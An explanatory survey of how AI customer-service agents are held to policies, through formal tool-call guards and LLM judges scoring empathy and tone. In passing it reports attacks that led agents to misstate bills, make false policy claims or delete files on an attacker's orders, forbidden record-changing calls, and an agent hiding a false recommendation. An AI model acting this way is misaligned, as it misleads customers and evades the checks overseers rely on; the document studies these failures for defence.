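LEANGUARD and NOMOS both check an agent's tool calls against formal rules before the calls run. LEANGUARD's rules are written in Lean, a programming language also used to write computer-checked proofs. When the agent proposes a call, LEANGUARD looks up the relevant records and earlier events, then allows or blocks the call. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom policies of *τ²-Bench*, covering only the parts that a check on tool calls can enforce. LEANGUARD let no forbidden call run, whereas agents without it made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records.

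LEANGUARD did much less against harmful text. In a separate test, attackers tried to make agents misbehave. When the harm lay in the reply to a customer-service or travel request, the attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without LEANGUARD and 30.2% with it. Across the whole test, 289 attacks still succeeded, but LEANGUARD allowed no calls that changed records in those attacks. The agents had, for example, misstated a bill or made a false claim about policy.

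Sankar and colleagues put harm in the response text out of scope, although code can check some text. A program could compare the bill amount in a message with the customer's account, much as the refund test searches for "$180". Some speech rules that these systems omit are therefore easier to encode than some of the rules they include.

LEANGUARD can block a change to a booking until the customer has agreed to it, but its formal rules can't interpret the customer's reply. In the *τ²-Bench* experiments, a separate model read the conversation and recorded whether the customer had confirmed. The proofs guarantee that the system won't use the same confirmation twice, but not that the customer gave it, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the model can record a confirmation wrongly.

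NOMOS also omits speech rules. Each of its rules has to name the tools it guards, so it can't include "be empathetic", which isn't tied to any tool. Even a rule about a tool call can lose the part about speech. The airline requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes, but only the yes became a formal condition. Yu and colleagues say that a machine can't check the listing, which seems too strong. Code could look for the flight number and price in the agent's message, though this check would have the same faults as the refund test.

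Leaving out the listing matters when measuring compliance. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, which also doesn't check whether the agent listed the details. They gave an LLM judge 159 of the calls that those rules had labelled, and it disagreed with the labels on 77. In 19 of these, the dispute was about whether the agent had listed the details properly. In another 30, the judge was wrong about facts that can be checked in the records, so it was not a safe substitute for the rules.

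*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which uses Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. FORGE's version of the airline's confirmation rule accepts a yes from anywhere earlier in the conversation, whichever reservation it concerned, whereas in NOMOS each attempted change uses up one yes. Suppose a customer agrees to add a bag, and the agent adds it and then cancels her flight without asking. The cancellation satisfies FORGE's rule but not NOMOS's.

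NOMOS's version also has a fault: it can block a booking the customer has agreed to. In one run, a customer said yes to a booking, but the agent's booking call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the system blocked it because it counted the customer's consent as already used by the failed attempt. The agent told the customer it couldn't complete the booking and transferred the conversation to a human. Both encodings are exact, but neither seems to be quite what the airline meant.

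NOMOS also makes the kinds of matching error shown in the table of speech tests. In a test with a travel assistant, it blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because the phrase contained none of the verbs its code looks for. In another test, it allowed an agent to delete files 1 and 2 on an attacker's orders because its code matched those file names to the item numbers of a list in the user's message.

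Developers also leave out some rules that would be easy to check. The airline and retail policies allow only one tool call at a time, which code can check by counting the calls. Palumbo and colleagues report that the benchmark doesn't explicitly score this rule and that their own formal policies don't enforce it. Without FORGE, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of the airline turns that used tools.

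### Asking a model inside a formal rule

A formal rule can also include a question for a language model to answer. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this for conditions that code can't check. In its system, a model writes a new policy for each task, with instructions to prefer code wherever code is enough. If the user asks the agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice, code checks that the agent reads the file first and sends one email to the right address. A model then gets the file and the email, and answers yes or no to whether the summary is faithful.

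FORGE applies the same idea to a speech rule. In one demonstration, several assistants work for a man called Alex, and the one that handles his private life must not tell the others why he is busy. The assistants exchange messages through a tool, so FORGE can inspect each message before delivering it. When the assistant that deals with his manager asked whether Alex was free, the first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents. Code identified which assistants were talking, and a model judged that the reply explained why he was busy. FORGE blocked it, and the next version gave only the times.

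A company could send its agent's messages to customers through a tool in the same way. Most of these systems don't cover ordinary replies. Sapien can't restrict an agent's final response, because sending it involves no tool call. FORGE didn't check final responses when Palumbo and colleagues tested it against attacks on AI assistants.

With this device, the formal part of the rule fixes whose messages it covers and what happens after a violation, while a model decides what counts as a reason for being busy. Palumbo and colleagues call such checks "inherently probabilistic", but FORGE reduces the model's answer to true or false, so the decision doesn't reflect any uncertainty in that answer. If the company replaces the model, it may in effect change the rule even though the wording stays the same.

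Exact tests also depend on judgement, since a programmer decides which words to look for, but anyone can read the code and work out what it will do with a new message. The failures in the table were found this way. A model's verdicts have to be compared with people's on real examples, and they may not be repeatable. Yu and colleagues, who used a model to draft their formal rules, found that its output varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so they ran it five times and took a majority vote.

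Putting the question inside a formal rule simplifies it and limits the damage if the model gets it wrong. "Does this text give reasons for being unavailable?" is much easier to answer than "Does the agent respect privacy?" Even if the model approves a bad summary, the surrounding code still lets the email go only to Alice.

Tiffany and colleagues relied on this when they measured Sapien's security. They assumed that an attacker controlled the agent and could make every model check pass. The policies still ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI assistants, depending on which model wrote the policies. Of the attacks that remained possible, 82% depended on the meaning of text, which code couldn't judge. The protection came from code that restricted things such as recipients and the order of calls.

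Code can check much less in an empathy rule. The shop could write "block the message if a model answers yes to 'Is this reply cold?'", and the rule would run. But the rule has no recipient or amount for code to check, so if the model mistakes a cold reply for a warm one, nothing else in the rule will block the reply.

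## How a language model judge scores a transcript against a speech rule

A company that uses an LLM judge has to write the question, such as "Is this reply cold?", and decide how much of the conversation each verdict covers, what else the judge reads, how the rubric defines its terms, and whether the judge returns a verdict or a score. Any of these choices can change the verdict on the same message. The company also has to compare the results with people's judgements.

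### One turn or the whole conversation

A judge can score each of the agent's messages separately or give one verdict on the whole conversation. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o score every agent turn from 1 to 5 on how well it fits the conversation, matches the database results and follows the policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent recommends a restaurant although its search found none, and later turns hide the mistake. The usual measures of task completion give this conversation full marks, but scoring each turn shows where the false recommendation happened.

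Some faults can only be seen by reading several turns. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. One customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A cheerful confirmation would look fine to anyone who didn't know the cart contained dairy. A judge can still score one turn at a time if it also reads the earlier ones, as the judge in *TD-Eval* does.

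The company then has to combine the turn scores. An average is a poor choice for speech rules, because sixteen polite messages and one insult average to a good score. Averages can also rank agents differently from a comparison of whole conversations. In tests by Acikgoz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-405B had a higher average turn score than GPT-4o (4.39 against 4.20). But when a judge compared whole conversations in pairs, GPT-4o came second of seven agents and Llama fifth.

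If one failed turn fails the whole conversation, the judge's mistakes add up. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of compliant turns, and an agent complies in all 17 of its turns. If the mistakes are independent, the judge passes every turn with probability 0.98^17, or about 0.71, so it wrongly fails about 29% of such conversations.

The judge's mistakes probably aren't independent, since an agent that ends every message with the same phrase may get the same wrong verdict each time. Depending on how much the mistakes cluster, the judge could flag from 2% to 34% of conversations that don't break the rule. If the mistakes were independent, keeping that share at 5% would require the judge to wrongly flag no more than about 0.3% of turns.

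The company could instead require two flagged turns before failing a conversation. That cuts the 29% to about 4.5%, but an agent could then insult each customer once and still pass. Where the rule permits, it is better to score only the turns it applies to. A rule about refusals might apply to two turns in a conversation, and a 2% chance of a mistake on each gives about a 4% chance of a mistake in the conversation.

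### What the judge reads

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge developed at Dialpad, a business communications company. The judge's prompt contains the agent's instructions and policy, the customer's goal, the success criteria, the available tools, the full conversation and the findings of a program that checks the tool calls.

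Under the prompt, the judge must hold the agent only to information the agent could see. If the camping shop's stock tool reports two tents when none are left, an agent that repeats the figure has made a false statement, but the tool is at fault.

Some of this material could distort a verdict on wording. If the prompt shows that a refund was correct, the judge might score a rude announcement of it too leniently. Laskar and colleagues instruct their judge not to let a high score on one question raise the score on another, though the model may not follow that instruction perfectly. A company could also ask about tone in a separate prompt that leaves out the criteria for success.

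Many models also write out private reasoning before they reply. For most speech rules the judge shouldn't read it, because the rules cover what the customer sees. An agent that reasons "this customer is wasting my time" and then writes a kind message has complied. Kind reasoning doesn't excuse a cold message either. (A rule against revealing the reasoning is an exception.)

*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at ByteDance from real customer-service data. It uses one judge prompt to score a reply against the policy and another to score the reasoning behind the reply. The policy judge reads the policy, the earlier conversation, the customer's question and the reply.

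### Writing the rubric

A judge with a short rubric can be less accurate than simply giving every conversation the same label. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge used at Nubank, a financial company, to check whether a support agent collected a full delivery address before sending a replacement card. With a first rubric of about 12 lines, the judge agreed with human labels on 68.9% of test conversations. Giving every conversation the more common label would have scored 77.8%.

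The rubric had two main gaps. It didn't limit the question to conversations about replacement cards, so the judge failed agents who were only answering a question about tracking. It also didn't cover customers who wanted the card sent to the address on file. Gupta and colleagues then used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions whose results best match human labels. Under the final rubric, which ran to about 80 lines, the judge first checks whether the customer needs a new card, whether it is a physical card and whether the address has changed, and only then considers what the agent asked. The rubric also excludes messages written by human staff.

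Accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the test set held only about 27 conversations (30% of 90), so the improvement over always giving the most common answer was only about three conversations. Still, the gaps are easy to recognise, and a speech rule is likely to have the same ones.

Suppose the camping shop's policy contains the rule "acknowledge the customer's problem before refusing". A full rubric might read as follows.

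*Question.* Did the agent acknowledge the customer's problem before refusing the request?

*Evidence.* Read the customer's and the agent's messages. Ignore tool calls, private reasoning and messages from human staff.

*Definitions.*

- A problem is something that the customer says has gone wrong or is causing difficulty. A request alone is not a problem.
- A refusal is the first statement that the shop won't do what the customer asked. A request for more information is not a refusal.
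- An acknowledgement shows, in any wording, that the agent has taken in this particular problem. "Sorry to hear that" would fit any complaint and does not count. Mentioning the problem only as a reason to refuse ("We don't cover leaks") does not count either.

*Steps.*

1. Quote the refusal. If there isn't one, answer "not applicable".
2. Quote the customer's description of the problem from before the refusal. If there isn't one, answer "not applicable".
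3. Look for an acknowledgement before the refusal, either in an earlier message or earlier in the same message. If you find one, quote it and answer "pass". If not, write "none" and answer "fail".

A reply passes if it acknowledges the customer's problem before refusing the refund, as in "A leak on your first night sounds miserable. I'm afraid I can't refund the tent." The reply "I can't refund the tent. A leak on your first night sounds miserable." fails because the acknowledgement comes second.

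In line 1 of a five-line example transcript, a customer writes, "My tent leaked on the first night and the kids had to sleep in the car. I want a refund." In line 2 the agent replies, "Sorry to hear that! What's your order number?" The customer answers in line 3, "5120." In line 4 the agent writes, "Thanks. You bought it in March and we only take returns for 60 days, so I can't refund it." It adds in line 5, "That must have been a horrible night with the children in the car. I can send you a free repair kit today."

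The refusal is "I can't refund it" in line 4, and the problem is the leak described in line 1. The apology in line 2 comes early enough but would fit any complaint. The agent acknowledges the problem well in line 5, but only after the refusal. The judge should therefore write "none" and answer "fail".

That may seem harsh on an agent that was kind in the end. If the shop doesn't mind which comes first, it should remove "before" from the rule. Otherwise one judge may enforce the sequence and another may overlook it. The definition of an acknowledgement matters just as much, because the same conversation would pass if "Sorry to hear that" counted.

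The rubric also leaves out some faults on purpose, such as sarcasm. The reply "So your tent leaked. What a tragedy. No refund." passes because it mentions the leak before refusing. The shop needs a separate question about sarcasm, because if this one covered both, a failure could mean either that the reply didn't mention the leak first or that it was sarcastic.

A rubric with too few categories also leads the judge to file faults under the wrong one. In the coffee-ordering system, the judge could score only whether the agent had understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies, though it could add a note about a suspected fault. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, it filed 113 under brand voice. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent had a tone problem.

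### A verdict or a score

The judges at Nubank return pass or fail, while the Dialpad judge gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for workflow, tool use, guardrails, communication and efficiency. The guardrails score covers refusing forbidden requests, protecting private data and checking identity. The communication score covers being concise and natural, avoiding repetition, and asking one question at a time. The tent conversation could score 5 for communication because none of those criteria concern the customer's problem.

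A scale can record that one reply is slightly curt and another insulting, but someone still has to decide which scores are acceptable. At Dialpad, a conversation passes only if it scores at least 4 for both workflow and guardrails, ends in an acceptable outcome, passes the basic checks on tool calls, and contains no false claim that the agent took an action. The communication score doesn't count, so an agent can score 1 on it and still pass.

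The coffee-ordering system had a more extreme version of this fault. Its release check depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests, not on the judge's scores. The judge noted suspected problems in 125 of 220 conversations, but all 220 passed.

A scale also needs a way to handle rules that don't apply. The Dialpad judge gives 5 for guardrails when a conversation doesn't test any. The best agent averaged 4.68 for guardrails and 3.51 for workflow. Laskar and colleagues attribute the high guardrail scores to how rare violations were, but the default of 5 must also raise the average. With a "not applicable" option, the shop can leave such conversations out and report the share of relevant refusals that passed.

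The policy judge in the ByteDance benchmark gives a single score from 1 to 5 for whether the agent followed the right steps, promised only what it was allowed to, used required wording, avoided prohibited wording, and kept to the right tone and format. A reply with the right steps and "minor issues" gets a 4, which could mean a missing phrase or a slightly cold tone. The judge also compares several replies and gives a 5 to a reply that is "fully compliant and best among responses". A fully compliant reply could therefore lose a point because another model wrote a better one. This may be useful for ranking models, but it makes the score a poor measure of compliance.

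Gao and colleagues use a separate yes-or-no judge for the most serious faults: replies that admit the company's liability, misstate the agent's role, promise too much or disparage someone. This seems the better design for a ban, since a good tone can't offset a forbidden promise.

A checklist lies between a single verdict and a general score, because it breaks the rule into small questions and counts the answers. Gao and colleagues also use weighted checklists when training their own agent. A model writes 8 to 16 items for each case, and a judge considers them together and gives a score from 1 to 5. In one example, a friendly form of address such as "Dear" has a weight of 3, while keeping internal rules confidential has a weight of −1. A negative weight should mark a fault, but this item describes good behaviour, so a judge that applied the weight literally would penalise an agent for keeping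 the rules confidential. An item called "No Tone Violations" in another checklist has the same problem.

Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, recorded students practising medical interviews, with one playing the doctor and another the patient. A GPT-4o-mini judge used a checklist to record what the doctor had covered, such as asking about allergies, and rated the interviews' naturalness, fluency and coherence on general scales. The table shows how closely its scores followed people's, using rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the interviews in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

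| What the judge scored | Interviews | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist, all scenarios | 67 | 0.33 |
| Checklist, only scenarios with a patient and no documents | Part of the 67 | 0.82 |
| Naturalness | 12 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | 12 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | 12 | 0.45 |

Bonzi and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable with the checklist, but call the results preliminary. The checklist clearly does better than the scales only in the simpler scenarios. Over all 67 interviews it does worse than fluency, although 12 interviews are too few to establish that difference. Each of the 12 had only two raters, who hardly agreed, so the judge had no consistent human opinion to match.

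The study also changes both the scoring format and what is scored. Its checklist covers facts, such as whether the doctor asked about allergies, while its scales cover style. A fairer test would score the same speech rule with both a checklist and a scale. Until someone does that, the better argument for checklists is that a person who disputes a result can see which item the judge got wrong.

### Evidence and repeated verdicts

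If the judge has to quote the transcript, a program can check parts of its verdict. For the refusal rubric, code can confirm that each quoted phrase occurs in the transcript, that the right person wrote it, and that the acknowledgement comes before the refusal. If a judge passed the tent conversation by quoting line 5, the code would reject the verdict. The code couldn't determine whether "Sorry to hear that" is specific enough, but a person checking the verdict would have only a few phrases to read.

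The order of the output may matter too, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. An explanation that follows the score can't have influenced it, unless the model also reasoned beforehand. The judge in *TD-Eval* writes its score first and then a justification of at most two sentences. The Dialpad judge also gives its scores first, followed by an explanation that must cite specific turns. The ByteDance prompts put the analysis first, and the refusal rubric puts quotations before the verdict.

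Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random mistakes. If each run wrongly flagged 2% of turns, independently of the other runs, a majority of three would wrongly flag only about 0.1%. But judges tend to repeat their verdicts, so a majority vote may change little. Im's judge repeated its verdicts, and Acikgoz and colleagues found little variation over five runs.

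Using different models as judges can reveal disagreements that would not appear in repeated runs of one model. Laskar and colleagues gave the same conversations to five judges. GPT-5.5 passed 33.8% of the conversations by the best agent, GPT-5.4, while Gemma-4-31B passed 58.6%, but all five judges ranked that agent first. On average, two judges agreed on 84.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.524. A majority vote would have produced a single pass rate, but without human labels there would be no way to tell whether it was more accurate than the strictest judge's.

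A clearer rubric can make judges agree more. On one of Nubank's questions, two related OpenAI models had a kappa of zero with the short rubric, because one of them gave every conversation the same label. With the rewritten rubric, their kappa was 0.745, and the kappa for two other models reached 0.95. Even judges that agree this closely could be making the same mistakes.

### Comparing the judge with people

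To check a judge's accuracy, a company needs human labels on conversations that it didn't use to write the rubric. At Nubank, three analysts labelled each conversation and explained their decisions in writing, and the majority label counted as correct. The prompt-writing program used 70% of the labelled conversations to write and choose rubrics, and the final test used the remaining 30%. Gupta and colleagues say that a few hundred good labels are enough. On the one reported question about manner, whether replies were concise, rewriting the rubric raised accuracy only from 74.0% to 76.9%.

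The human labels have to be independent of the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of systems that recommend products missing from the catalogue, used a labelling form that showed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls people's answers towards the verdict.

The sample also has to contain enough violations. In the first *TD-Eval* labelling round, people gave nearly 90% of the turns a 4 or 5, so those ratings are little use for checking how a judge scores bad messages. The labels must also match the rule being scored. Gao and colleagues compared their policy judge with experts on 200 replies and found a rank correlation of 0.892. That is good evidence for the combined policy score, but the judge could have reached it by assessing the steps well, even if it assessed prohibited wording badly.

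### Correcting the observed violation rate

Once a company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the violation rate that the judge reports. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the conversations that break a rule and wrongly flags 5% of those that comply. The 80% is its *sensitivity*. Its *specificity*, the share of compliant conversations that it passes, is 95%. The observed rate is then a mixture of correct and wrong flags:

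observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 8% of conversations, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%.

In a thousand conversations, 40 would break the rule. The judge would catch 32 of them and wrongly flag 48 of the 960 that comply, so 60% of its 80 flags would be wrong. The correction fixes the estimated violation rate but doesn't identify the 48 wrongly flagged conversations. Someone has to read all 80 flagged conversations to find them, and 8 violations remain among the 920 that the judge passed.

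Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The 2025 paper also shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The judge in this example overstates the violation rate when fewer than 20% of conversations break the rule, and understates it when more do.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

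- The human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disputes, which is optimistic for tone.
- The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on new conversations as on the labelled ones. The share of violations may differ between the two sets.
- The labelled sample is independent of the conversations whose rate the company wants to estimate, a condition set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).
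- The judge flags violations more often than compliant conversations. If it flags both equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. If the two rates are close, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the correction becomes unstable.

When violations are rare, the estimated violation rate depends heavily on how often the judge flags compliant conversations. If the judge in the example flags 7% of them instead of 5%, the true violation rate is 1.4%, and if it flags 8%, the true rate is zero. A mistake about sensitivity matters less. If the judge catches only 60% of violations, the true rate is about 5.5%.

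A company therefore needs many labelled conversations that comply. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty and an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten percentage points wide, which is still too wide to measure a rare violation. Suppose the shop's judge has scored 1,000 conversations, and the shop estimated the judge's error rates from 100 labelled violations and 100 labelled compliant conversations. The formula then gives a 95% interval for the violation rate from zero to about 9%. With 1,000 labelled compliant conversations, the interval narrows to about 1% to 7%.

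The violations are harder to collect. At a true rate of 4%, the shop would have to read about 2,500 random conversations to find 100 violations. It could write bad replies itself, but those might be easier for the judge to spot than real ones, which would make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. The study of product recommendations had only three labelled examples of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction for reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. A zero produced this way means that the observed rate was no higher than the expected rate of wrong flags, and some violations may still have occurred. The correction cannot help with the release check in the coffee-ordering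 system because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the formula cannot estimate a rate from a check that never flags anything.

A shop that changes its agent may also need new labels. The same labels work for several agents only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on all of them. If the shop replaces a chatty agent with a terse one, and the judge tends to mistake short replies for cold ones, the judge will wrongly flag the new agent more often. A correction based on the old labels will leave some of those wrong flags in the violation count.

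## Rules on empathy and tone

A shop's rule to "be empathetic" could describe the agent, its words or their effect on the customer. A reply can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another, so whether a short reply counts as cold depends on which one the shop means.

### What "be empathetic" could require

A grader can't tell from a transcript whether an agent has empathy as a trait. A gradable rule therefore has to be about either empathic wording or whether the customer felt understood, and graders usually have to guess how the customer felt.

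Tone, politeness and warmth are also distinct. Tone is the attitude the wording conveys, such as formal, brisk or cheerful. Politeness means following the usual conventions of respect, such as saying "please" and not insulting people. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a language model's *warmth* as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions.

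"Happy camping!" was polite, cheerful and warm, but it wasn't empathetic because it ignored the customer's father. "Please accept my sympathy. I have cancelled the order." is stiff, but it acknowledges her trouble.

Researchers sometimes mix these qualities too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, contains instructions for rewriting a model's replies to be warmer. These include showing empathy specific to the user's situation, but also using an informal style, contractions and an inclusive "we". An agent could follow several of these instructions just by using contractions.

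Three conversations at the camping shop show how much the choice of meaning matters:

- *A scripted apology.* A customer's tent leaked and her children slept in the car. The agent replies, "We apologise for any inconvenience this may have caused."
- *A brief fix.* A customer at a campsite writes that the stove won't light and the children are hungry. The agent replies, "Turn the red valve a quarter turn left, then press the igniter." The stove lights.
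- *Warmth for someone in a hurry.* A customer at the collection desk has a queue behind him and needs his order number fast. The agent replies, "Oh, queues are so stressful, and I really feel for you! Let's sort this out together." It gives the number two sentences later.

| What the rule requires | Scripted apology | Brief fix | Warmth for someone in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | Pass | Pass | Pass |
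| Warm wording | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Acknowledging this customer's difficulty | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Making the customer feel understood | Probably fail | Probably pass | Probably fail |

The replies all score the same on politeness. A grader can check the requirements for warmth and acknowledgement from the wording, but would then fail the reply that got the children fed and pass the one that held up a queue. Using the requirement about feeling understood, the grader reaches more sensible verdicts, but only by guessing.

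The shop would do better with a narrower rule, such as "if the customer describes a difficulty, acknowledge it briefly and specifically, unless the customer is in a hurry". The reply about the stove would pass if it began "Let's get those children fed." A separate rule could cover whether the agent solved the problem, so that a kind tone can't make up for an unhelpful reply.

### Agreement between experts, crowdworkers and models

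The narrower rule is useful only if different graders apply it in the same way. Kumar and colleagues tested how well people and models agree on questions of this sort. They used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. There were 50 conversations from each of four datasets, and each dataset had its own rating framework. The frameworks contain 21 questions in all:

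- *Empathetic Dialogues* has three questions, on whether the replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings, stayed on topic and were easy to read.
- *EPITOME*, used here on replies to mental-health posts on Reddit, has three questions, on warmth, exploring the person's experience and showing an understanding of it.
- *Perceived Empathy* has nine questions, most of them about how the reply would make the person feel, for example validated or cared for.
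- *Lend an Ear* has six questions about what the supporter did in a conversation about a problem at work, including faults such as dismissing emotions.

Three communication experts, who all co-wrote the paper, rated every conversation, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' ratings were similar, so the main analysis uses only Gemini's. The third group of raters was crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Most of their ratings came from earlier studies.

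The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that treats a four-point disagreement on the scale as 16 times as serious as a one-point one. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini.

Gemini's slight lead doesn't make it a better rater than an expert. Its ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less erratic than any one expert's. Its prompt also included three example conversations scored by the experts, while the experts had only a brief overview of each framework. Kumar and colleagues expect that proper training would have raised the experts' agreement.

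The paper gives the median kappa between experts and crowdworkers as 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion. The median of the 21 values in its table is 0.33, so 0.20 is probably a mistake. Either way, the crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less than Gemini did.

The medians hide large differences between questions:

| Question, shortened | Two experts (median) | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
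|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supporter encourage the person to elaborate? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Does the reply express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Would the reply make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Did the replies show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Did the supporter dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

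Raters can see when a supporter encourages someone to elaborate, usually by asking a question, but they have to infer a dismissal from what a remark implies. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed with the experts, while the others thought the remark validated the person's emotions, encouraged elaboration or demonstrated understanding.

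Dismissals may have been rare, which tends to lower kappa, but that can't fully explain Gemini's 0.17, because the experts reached 0.49 with one another on the same conversations. Gemini's low agreement is a serious weakness for a company, because dismissive replies are the violations it wants to find.

The question about understanding the person's feelings is probably the closest to the simple rule "be empathetic". Gemini's kappa with the experts on that question was 0.35, far below the median of 0.60. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts exceeded 0.58 only on the question about warmth or concern, so a company that only wants warm wording may not need experts to label its test conversations.

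Adding questions doesn't always provide more information. The experts' answers to eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions were almost entirely predictable from their answers to the rest. For example, a reply that seemed likely to make someone feel validated usually seemed likely to make them feel accepted too.

The cut-off between pass and fail on a scale can also change how accurate a rater appears. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert's ratings with the crowdworkers' on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted. The expert's F1, a common accuracy score that runs from 0 to 100, ranged from 45 to 95 depending on where they split the seven-point scale.

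### Whose judgement counts

The people who had described their problems also rated the replies on six of the Perceived Empathy questions. Crowdworkers' ratings agreed with theirs more than the experts' ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. If "be empathetic" means that customers should feel understood, experts may be the wrong standard, in which case a judge that copied them perfectly would make the same errors.

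Kumar and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and the people who received the replies may also have been generous, perhaps because a low rating seemed rude. The experts' stricter ratings lower weighted kappa even if experts and recipients ranked the replies in the same order. Comparing the rankings would show whether the experts misjudged which replies helped.

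Who should do the rating also depends on the rule. Communication experts' ratings are a reasonable standard for a rule about wording, since experts can point to the phrase behind a rating. For a rule about how customers feel, the shop should ask customers, though some will give a high rating because they got a refund.

These results come from strangers discussing personal troubles. None of the supporters had to follow a company policy or refuse a refund. They were all human, so the study doesn't show how well Gemini rates the fluent, apologetic messages that language models tend to write.

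### Empathy in service conversations

Judges have had mixed results in customer service. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at NatWest, a British bank, that talks to customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends each case to the right team. The bank's specialists held trial conversations with the agent and answered yes-or-no questions about them. One question was about empathy, which the paper defines as "sensitivity towards the customer's situation", and another was about whether the conversation could frustrate a customer.

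A GPT-4.1 judge also gave yes-or-no ratings, and it agreed with people about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. On more objective matters, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the bank's rules, agreement was 79% to 92% in the paper's results but 76% to 92% in its conclusion.

Agreement of 60% on a yes-or-no question may be no better than chance. If the judge and the specialists had each answered "yes" for a random three quarters of the conversations, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time. The paper reports neither kappa nor the share of "yes" answers, so the real chance level is unknown. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally delicate cases once the agent is in use.

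Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, got much better agreement with a more detailed rubric. Their benchmark, ServiceBench, has 2,500 complaints based on public messages to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. A simulated customer reveals the details gradually, depending on how the agent responds. A GPT-5 judge then reads the finished conversation and scores three kinds of fairness from 1 to 5:

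- *Interactional justice* is how well the agent treated the customer.
- *Procedural justice* is whether the agent handled the complaint clearly and credibly, for example by explaining what would happen next.
- *Distributive justice* is whether the outcome was fair, given the harm and the company's responsibility for it.

Empathy comes under interactional justice. The judge is told to look for specific attention to the customer's concern and emotional state, and not to reward "politeness, fluency, or generosity by themselves", so a scripted apology should score badly. Follow-up questions count in the agent's favour only if they help the customer feel heard and move the conversation forward.

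Three people rated 200 of the conversations for comparison. With this rubric, they agreed about as well on how the agent treated people (interactional justice) as on what it gave them (distributive justice). The average rank correlation between two people was 0.81 for interactional justice, 0.77 for distributive justice and 0.83 for procedural justice. GPT-5's correlation with the combined human ratings for interactional justice was 0.83.

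The rubric shouldn't get all the credit for the improvement over the bank's 60%. Some agents in the benchmark were much worse than others, and conversations that differ a lot are easier to rank. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. Llama 3.3 70B, another judge in the test, had a correlation of 0.79, but its scores were wrong by 0.70 points on average, twice GPT-5's error. A company with a pass mark of 4 could get very different pass rates from the two judges.

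All the agents scored higher for outcomes (distributive justice) than for treatment (interactional justice). GPT-5's scores as an agent were 18.9% higher for outcomes. Many agents offered money before the customer had explained much of the complaint. Qwen3-32B offered a goodwill payment in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant details.

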